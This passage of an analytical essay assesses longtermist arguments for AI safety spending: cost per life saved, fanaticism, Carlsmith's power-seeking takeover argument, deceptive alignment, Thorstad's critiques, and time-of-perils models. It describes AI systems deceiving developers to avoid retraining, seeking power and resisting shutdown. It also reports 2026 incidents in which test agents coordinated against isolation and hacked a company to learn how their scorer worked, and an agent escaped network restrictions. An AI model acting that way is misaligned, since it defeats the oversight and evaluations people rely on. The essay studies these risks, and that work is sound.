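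Depopulation also reduces N less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance of only 30 billion more lives and a 10% chance of 10¹⁴. N is then about 10¹³, a tenth of the restricted estimate. N would be close to 30 billion only if you were almost certain that fertility will never recover and nothing else will replace the missing births.

Geruso and Spears worry more that a small population, with fewer scientists and engineers, might lose its complex economy and become easier to wipe out. They use 10 million births a year as a rough marker of danger, but admit that the number is arbitrary. The world last had so few births around 800 BCE, and our species survived. However, a population that small might never have the economy to settle space, so their argument counts more against the larger scenarios than against the first.

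They accept that artificial wombs or non-human minds might one day make up for the missing people, but they doubt that anyone should be confident this will happen within 300 years. Depopulation, they write, "could win the race". Advanced AI, however, seems likely to arrive before the population starts to fall. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, whereas Newberry cites a 2016 survey in which machine-learning experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2061. The previous section left open whether such systems would be conscious.

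### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill combine these figures for N with their guesses about AI. They guess that the risk is 0.1% and that $1 billion would cut it by a hundredth, an absolute reduction of one in 100,000. Each $100 would then reduce the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Multiplying this by N gives a trillion expected lives per $100 on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives.

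They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics:

| Use of $100 | Lives, N = 10²⁴ | Lives, N = 10¹⁸ | Lives, N = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI beats the nets in every column, and it is also the cause with the least evidence behind its numbers. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. Nobody has comparable data on rogue superintelligence. The inputs to the AI calculation vary a great deal in quality:

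| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of saving a life with nets | $4,000 | Evidence, from impact evaluations by the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Chance of AI catastrophe this century | 0.1% | Judgement, set well below the 5% median in surveys of experts |
| Share of that risk that $1 billion removes | 1% | Stipulated |
| Restricted estimate of N | 10¹⁴ | Part evidence (species lifespans, UN projections), part extrapolation |
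| Low and main estimates of N | 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ | Stipulated, as minimum credences in space settlement or digital life |

The calculation also assumes that avoiding the AI catastrophe would secure the whole expected future, which is doubtful if other dangers remain.

Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of assumptions on which AI safety would save fewer lives per dollar than the nets. If N were 10¹⁴, the chance of catastrophe 0.001%, and the share of that risk removed by $1 billion also 0.001%, then $100 would save only 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. The tiny chance of catastrophe looks overconfident, given what experts believe. The tiny share removed is easier to defend, since someone might think that AI safety will turn out to be either easy enough that companies solve it anyway or so hard that another billion dollars makes no difference.

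The result also depends on the future being long. If we replace N with the 30 billion lives in Geruso and Spears's projection, $100 spent on AI saves at most 0.03 lives, about the same as the nets. With the other inputs unchanged, AI spending can still beat the nets by a wide margin without humanity settling other galaxies, but only if there is a decent chance that humanity will last much longer than that projection implies.

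### Fanaticism

Even if the inputs are right, many people distrust the multiplication. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved.

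Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies you should give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable outcomes can be. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a story in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good deal, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps going. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night holding a ticket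 for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

There are three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. You can be timid and say that at some point the devil's offer is no longer worth taking, however large the prize. Or you can deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most of the debate is about whether we can accept timidity.

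One way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling. If extra happy years add less and less value near the ceiling, ten times as many years may be hardly any better, and so not worth even a slight extra risk. This is fairly plausible for a single life, which might eventually get boring. It is much less plausible for a population, because an additional happy person enjoys life just as much when billions of others do too. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because another year of agony doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

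Another way is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. But then a tiny drop in probability across the threshold makes a prize of any size count for nothing. The rule's result also depends on how we divide up our choices. A thousand small chances may each fall below the threshold even though their combined probability is well above it.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) makes a third proposal, which is to replace expected value with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach or exceed every level of value, and more likely to do so for some level. In the rescue example, neither option dominates, because the safe option gives a better chance of saving at least a thousand people and the gamble gives a better chance of saving more. A theory that only required us to avoid dominated options would therefore let us save the thousand. By itself,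 though, such a rule also leaves open many ordinary choices that expected value settles.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One is that what we should do can depend on remote events we cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. For example, if there is a ceiling on the total value of history, the value added by another billion happy lives depends on how close history already is to that ceiling, and so partly on how many ancient Egyptians lived well. An archaeologist's discovery could then change whether we should fund a risky project today. Wilkinson also argues that those who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

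Beckstead and Thomas find that timid theories also depend on remote events, and that they tend to require extreme caution in some cases while recommending long shots in others. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the argument from remote events and a second argument of Wilkinson's, and raises objections that have kept the dispute unresolved.

Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. These theories also imply that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good, a problem that arises again for infinite futures. If we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value, any credence in a reckless theory is enough to make us act recklessly.

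Since both positions are so costly, longtermists would do better with an argument that didn't require fanaticism in the first place.

### Whether AI risk is a tiny-probability case

Greaves and MacAskill think their argument may not require fanaticism when applied to society's decisions. On their assumptions, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. We routinely act on smaller chances without considering it fanatical. For example, we wear helmets and seat belts, though cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median in the surveys they cite, the same spending has a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing it.

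But this reply addresses only one of the probabilities in the calculation. The main and low estimates of N can also depend on a very small chance that the future will be enormous. If the main estimate comes from a one-in-a-trillion credence in settling the Milky Way, the chance that the $1 billion saves such a future is one in 10¹⁷. Someone who refuses to base decisions on tiny probabilities will disregard most of the trillion lives per $100.

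The restricted estimate still stands, provided that it comes from a future of about a million years that we think reasonably likely. On that estimate, AI safety spending still does far better than the nets, at 100 lives to 0.025, and even a 90% chance of permanent depopulation would only reduce the 100 to about 10. Society can therefore reject fanaticism and still have a strong case for spending on AI safety, if the guess about what $1 billion achieves is roughly right. The same isn't true of the asteroid and pandemic projects, which do worse than the nets on the restricted estimate.

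For a single donor, by contrast, AI safety is a bet on a tiny probability. If effects are proportional to money, a $10,000 donation to AI safety reduces the risk by one in ten billion, while the same sum spent on bed nets would save two or three lives. Greaves and MacAskill struggle to find everyday decisions that depend on such small chances. Their closest example is putting on a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that this isn't why people do it.

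But it would be odd if this settled the question. A hundred thousand such donations make up the $1 billion, and we have just seen that a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is not unusual. If each donor may dismiss their contribution as too unlikely to matter, all of them may, and the money is never raised. We don't normally accept that reasoning from voters, who also have very little chance of changing the result. The donor can reply that a voter isn't usually giving up the chance to save two or three people from malaria, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that this difference may be relevant.

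## How uncontrolled superintelligence could permanently curtail the future

When Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives $100 would save, they count a catastrophe as the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. That is right for extinction, but AI systems could also seize power, do terrible damage and later lose it, in which case most of those people would still live. The harm from an AI takeover therefore depends mostly on how long it lasts.

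### Why the damage has to last

Suppose that civilisation would otherwise last a million years with a steady population. AI systems seize power and keep it for a thousand years, during which nobody's life is worth anything. Then people regain control and live as well as they would have done anyway. Many generations would live and die under AI control, but the thousand years would be only 0.1% of the million. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* equates one percentage point of existential risk with ten million years of delay. By that measure, a thousand-year delay matters about as much as a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

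This is why longtermists care so much about persistent states. A simple model gives an idea of how stable such a state has to be. If a regime has the same chance q of falling in every century, then on average

duration = 1/q centuries

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would last 10,000 years on average. No state in history has come close to lasting that long, but 10,000 years is still only 1% of a million-year future. For a regime to have an even chance of surviving the full million years, its chance of falling each century would have to be about 1 in 14,000 or lower.

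Longtermists have to argue both that a hostile AI could take control and that almost nothing could dislodge it afterwards. They don't need the second claim if a short-lived regime would do lasting harm, for example by leaving the survivors too few or too poor to rebuild.

### Extinction, disempowerment and lock-in

Human extinction would last because no humans would be left to reverse it. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or machines might recreate humans from stored genetic data, but humans could do nothing to bring about either outcome once they were extinct. The value lost would also depend on whether the AI left behind was conscious and lived well.

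Humans might instead survive but permanently lose control over everything that matters. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are at our mercy even though no single person or institution rules the world. Likewise, many AI systems could compete with one another and still collectively exclude humans from power.

This kind of disempowerment could last because the AI systems would work to preserve it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup. If AI systems also ran most of science and the economy, their advantage over humans would probably grow. Humans might recover if they still had capable AI systems on their side, if the ruling systems came into conflict with one another, or if those systems chose to give power back.

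Disempowerment is less certain to be a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment" and argues that it could often fall well short of catastrophe. People might live long and pleasant lives under AI systems that treated them kindly. Carlsmith objects to humans losing power involuntarily, to systems we failed to control, but he doesn't assume that humans should always keep it.

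Lock-in means that one group's or one system's values become fixed indefinitely. Unlike the other two outcomes, it doesn't require any AI to disobey. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could bring it about, so research that only makes AI do what its owner wants would not prevent lock-in and might make it easier.

Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs changed course, soldiers refused orders or foreign powers intervened. AI could remove most of these weaknesses. Software can keep enforcing the same orders, and it can check its current values against exact backups. A regime would still be vulnerable to rivals outside its reach, to errors that its checks missed, and to its own leaders changing their minds if they had kept the power to change the system. It would probably have to control the whole world to last for a million years.

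How bad lock-in would be depends on which values are locked in, but even decent people should be wary of locking in their own. If the most enlightened government of 1700 had been able to make its values permanent, we might still have slavery.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the takeover argument in a report as a chain of six claims. He later cut the report to less than half its length, and the shorter version became the chapter "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

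The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to meet objectives. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. These systems need not be superintelligent, since they could be worse than humans at many other things.

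Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the previous steps have already happened, and all of them refer to the period up to 2070. These are his figures from 2021:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
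| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith called it "highly-unstable" and subjective, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which he announced the chapter, he quotes its conclusion, which also puts the risk above 10%.

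Halving any one step halves the total, from 5.1% to about 2.6%, and halving two leaves 1.3%. Increases are more limited because no step can exceed 100%. Making step 6 certain raises the total only to 5.4%, whereas making step 3 or step 5 certain would multiply it by two and a half. If you treat steps 1 and 2 as certain, perhaps because of how fast AI has advanced since 2021, the total becomes 9.9%. This is close to Carlsmith's later estimate, and it doesn't require any more pessimism about whether we can control AI.

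The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had estimated the numbers himself before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then revised to about 4%. He was slightly more hopeful than Carlsmith about remedies, but thought the difference was tiny compared with how uncertain everyone is. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher who tried the exercise, expected capable systems to arrive much sooner than Carlsmith did.

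A chain like this is easy to misuse. The 40% in step 5 is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, and it is hard to keep that condition in mind while choosing a number. Splitting an event into many steps can also make it look unlikely, simply because people are reluctant to write down 99%. Carlsmith added an appendix to guard against problems with multi-step arguments.

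Carlsmith gives many reasons to doubt step 5, the step that introduces permanence. If an AI tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, its developers may notice and shut it down. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still be no match for the best organisations, especially when those organisations have their own AI. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and power-seeking systems might get in each other's way.

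He also expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie or break out of test environments while people can still stop them. But he doesn't think we should rely on these. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so there could be fewer warnings even if the problem remained. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but it is still getting worse.

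### Instrumental convergence

Steps 3 and 4 depend largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same means. A machine whose goal is to map the ocean floor and one whose goal is to breed better roses would both fail if someone switched them off, and both could use more money and computers. They therefore have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, even if they don't fear death or enjoy power. Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the idea in 2012 and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means.

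Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a version of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. As Thorstad explains their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward R(s) in each state s. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. V*(s) is the most discounted reward it can collect starting from s. The power of a state is then

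Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. They subtract R(s) because power concerns only what the agent can get later, and the factor at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions.

A small example shows how most ways of assigning rewards can favor avoiding shutdown. A patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown and the two room states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the agent prefers the room in the other four. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only 1% of the possible assignments.

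Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Roughly, if one option opens up every possibility that another does, and more, it is the best choice under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the other. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

### How training could produce such goals

The argument also needs an explanation of how an AI would acquire dangerous goals, since nobody wants to build them in. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers future systems trained in the same way as today's most capable ones. Developers first train a large neural network on a vast amount of data, then fine-tune it, usually by rewarding behaviour they like. This shapes the system's goals only indirectly, because developers can reward only its behaviour.

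Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that such a system could learn to deceive people because deception earns more reward. It could also form goals that it keeps in situations unlike those in its fine-tuning, and pursue them by seeking power. It might seem aligned with what we want when it wasn't.

Ngo returned to the subject with Bales in *Deceit and Power*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad discusses this chapter along with other work on how an AI's goals can go wrong, for example when developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

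An AI system can also acquire the wrong goal through goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The reward was correct, but during training, pursuing keys had worked just as well as pursuing open chests.

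Deception could make such mistakes hard to find. If a system has a long-term goal its developers would dislike, and understands that they will retrain it if they find out, its best plan is to behave well until they deploy it and it has more influence. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to try this clumsily, as children tell lies that adults see through. But catching clumsy attempts is poor preparation for catching deception by a system much cleverer than its developers.

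Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, thinks this scenario is too demanding because the system has to care more about what it can achieve after escaping oversight than about everything it can achieve before. The first stage of training covers roughly the whole internet, so a system that understood its situation would expect to wait a very long time. Wheaton sees little reason why training should produce such long-term goals. This is a good objection to deception that starts early in training. It is weaker for systems that developers deliberately train on long tasks, although even a task that takes days is far shorter than a plan that takes years.

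### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad, who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, thinks supporters of the takeover argument move too quickly between three claims. Goal Realization, which he doesn't dispute, is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents will probably seek power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the takeover argument requires this last claim and that nobody has established it.

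His main example is money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most of us want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. To show that AI is dangerous, one has to show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would find disempowering humanity an acceptable way to achieve its goals.

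A misaligned AI wouldn't necessarily curtail the future permanently. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, because we didn't want it to have that goal, but it would pose little threat. Thorstad says the argument needs much more severe misalignment. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so much that achieving enough of it would outweigh that harm.

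Thorstad doesn't think the evidence from training supports this. The agents with the bucket and the keys were very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research in a similar case. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that systems with this much understanding are much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally.

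This is a strong reply to Russell's story, which requires a machine that can cure cancer but can't understand what we meant. It is much less effective against Carlsmith, who expects advanced systems to understand what people want but worries that they may not care. A system that was really kind would refuse to infect anyone, but so would one that wanted to be deployed, so asking the question can't tell us which one we have. GPT-4o very probably had no secret plan, but the test is least informative for the more capable systems that Carlsmith's argument is about.

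The bank example has a similar weakness. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his other values forbid robbing it, but the two sides disagree about whether training will reliably give AI such values and make them strong enough.

A different reply is that takeover may not require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since Carlsmith's fifth step is about power-seeking "in aggregate". Humans disempowered the chimpanzees without anyone setting out to do it, by clearing one forest after another for ordinary reasons. Many AI systems, each taking a moderate amount of power, might disempower us in the same way. This helps Carlsmith but doesn't restore the whole argument, because he would still have to explain why we couldn't stop these systems along the way.

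Thorstad also raises three objections to Turner's theorems. The most straightforward is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An AI trying to take over would resist being switched off, but so might an AI with no such aim. Turner counts an agent as gaining power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to help people or save the whales. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who notes that getting rid of humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

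Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so by Turner's reasoning most agents should go there. If a clever agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that most agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

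Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. The theorems count how many ways of rearranging an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but real agents don't get their values through such rearrangements. An AI will get its values from training, as Thorstad got his from his upbringing. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options could mean that most rearrangements of his values favoured a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

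I would put the point against the theorems no more strongly than that.

Supporters of the takeover argument can accept all three objections and rely instead on what Ngo and others say about training. The theorems would then only help explain why a badly chosen goal might make an AI resist correction. Gallow, arguing from the opposing side, reaches the similar conclusion that we can't show an AI would seek power in a harmful way without assuming something substantive about what it wants.

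Thorstad claims that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. That would not show that the danger is small, and he does not estimate it. His critique mainly concerns steps 3 and 4. Halving the probabilities of both steps would lower Carlsmith's original estimate to 1.3%, but lowering it to the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume would require a fiftyfold cut.

### The incidents of 2026

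In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

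These agents ran on models much more capable than GPT-4o, but whatever they understood about right and wrong did not keep them within bounds. This is evidence against Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will make AI much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. It also shows that large numbers of agents can work together on something nobody authorised.

It is much weaker evidence for a lasting takeover. Finding out how a scorer works is a narrow aim, and METR's explanation doesn't require a wish to rule people or keep power after the test. OpenAI also contained the agents, and it paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. But in September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run too. People could still correct these systems, but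 correcting them once had not solved the problem, which is roughly what Carlsmith expected of warning shots.

Developers' ratings of their models mostly describe what the models can do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Carlsmith lists hacking among the ways an AI could gain power, so the rating is relevant to step 5, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to attempt a takeover or to succeed.

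### Estimates of the risk

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure ought to be lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Since it was twice as high, we shouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

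In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events, was 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, so a takeover that left billions alive but powerless would not have counted. Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 25% by 2100, according to the newsletter Future Matters in 2022.

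All these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The forecasts show that estimates from people who have thought about the question can differ by a factor of ten or more, even allowing for differences in what they were asked.

Differences in values don't seem to explain much of the disagreement about existential risk from AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, but the disagreement is familiar. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable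 and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether we could recover from a failure.

LeCun expects defences to keep up with attacks, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks your own AI assistant will block other AIs that try to manipulate you, as a spam filter blocks spam. The record of earlier technologies is encouraging, but it comes from attacks that left the defenders able to respond. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. That standard is too strict if we can recover from most failures, since we would lose the future only through those we can't recover from.

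## What averting one catastrophe would secure

The value of keeping control of superintelligence this century depends on how long civilisation would last afterwards and how well its members would live. People would still have to survive later centuries. When Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small cut in AI risk by all the lives that might follow, they treat averting one catastrophe as if it secured the whole expected future.

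### The same risk every century

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad grants longtermists most of their ethics, letting them rank outcomes by total welfare, maximise expected value and count later lives in full. He objects to their arithmetic, starting from a simple model he takes from Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value v (now the value of a century, not of one life) and the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

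We get the value of this century only if we survive it, which has probability 1 − r. We get the value of the next only if we survive both, which has probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, this comes to 0.8v ÷ 0.2 = 4v. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. We would be sure of this century's v, and we would enter the next century with the same prospects we have now, worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, so eliminating a one-in-five chance of extinction would gain us the value of just one extra century.

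The gain is v whatever the risk. If r were 2%, the future would be worth 49v, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 50v. A higher risk gives us more to remove but leaves less to save, and the two effects cancel. For the same reason, halving a 20% risk does as much good as halving a 2% risk. But cutting the risk by one percentage point gains less when the risk is higher, 0.05v at 20% compared with 0.5v at 2%.

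Longtermists can reply that later centuries may be better or more populous than ours. Thorstad also models this possibility. If value grows steadily, from v in the first century to 10v in the tenth, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v. The same cut gains 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction. With a risk of 0.2% per century, the three gains are 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v. So growth can make the gain astronomical, but mainly on the assumption that extinction is already unlikely.

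Making the protection last doesn't help much either. An institution that somehow cut the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would gain only five-ninths of v, and one that cut it to 2% would gain 45v.

A single century is still worth a lot. Suppose the value of a century, v, is ten billion lives and total risk, r, stays at 20%. On Greaves and MacAskill's guesses, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, which would save v/r, or 50 billion lives. So $100 saves 0.05 lives, compared with 100 on their restricted estimate and 0.025 for mosquito nets. Thorstad's model lowers the restricted estimate by a factor of 2,000, but AI safety still saves twice as many lives per dollar as the nets. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% rather than 0.1%, $100 saves 2.5 lives. All these figures for AI safety still depend on the guess that $1 billion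 removes a hundredth of the risk.

### The time of perils

Averting the catastrophe is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% in each later one. If we survive this century, the centuries after it are worth 9,999v, and this century brings the total to 10,000v. Removing a 20% chance of losing that total gains 2,000v, compared with v in the earlier case.

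The time of perils is the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad thinks it offers pessimists their best way to defend the enormous importance of reducing risk, but only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. This table gives his figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a 20% risk in each perilous century:

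| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow if you survive. Your chance of surviving is 64%, and it makes sense to spend a great deal to improve it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and it might be better to enjoy the time you had.

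Sagan and Ord hope that the risk will fall as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, and tests it with one kind of wisdom, unity. China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world state that cared about everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them does. That might lead it to take extinction up to seven times as seriously, but the risk has to fall 2,000-fold to get from 20% to 0.01%.

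In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, some people produce consumer goods, which raise the risk of extinction, while others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers into safety. Under some assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

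Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the concerns of pessimists, who fear new technology more than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous itself. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. In practice, each country bears only part of the risk and would rather others paid.

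Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all sources. Thorstad questions whether a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth. Colonies light years away might have time to prepare, but people won't build those for many centuries.

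He leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that superintelligence could itself end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single authority able to manage existential risks. It might detect an engineered virus before it spread, or stop anyone from building a hostile rival. If so, keeping control of superintelligence would protect us well beyond this one dangerous century.

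The gain then depends heavily on how people avert the catastrophe. If they build a superintelligence that keeps acting in their interests, they might gain thousands of times v. If they only delay superintelligence by a century, the next generation faces the same danger, and the gain stays close to v unless people use the time to make the technology safe.

However, an AI-backed order would have to be extraordinarily stable to keep risk at 0.01% per century for a million years. Anyone who objects to the argument about takeover by doubting that a hostile AI regime could last that long should have similar doubts about a friendly one. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth would also be hard to remove if it turned out to be bad.

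Longtermists don't have to be sure about any of this. If you think there's a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, removing this century's risk gains at least 200v in expectation. Ten per cent isn't a tiny probability, so this reply doesn't require fanaticism. I think it is the best answer to Thorstad, but the 10% still needs support, and recent history provides little. As Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, most of the risks that worry us today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and our descendants may discover new ones too.

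### Other dangers in the background

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a working paper that appeared in the journal *Ethics* in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

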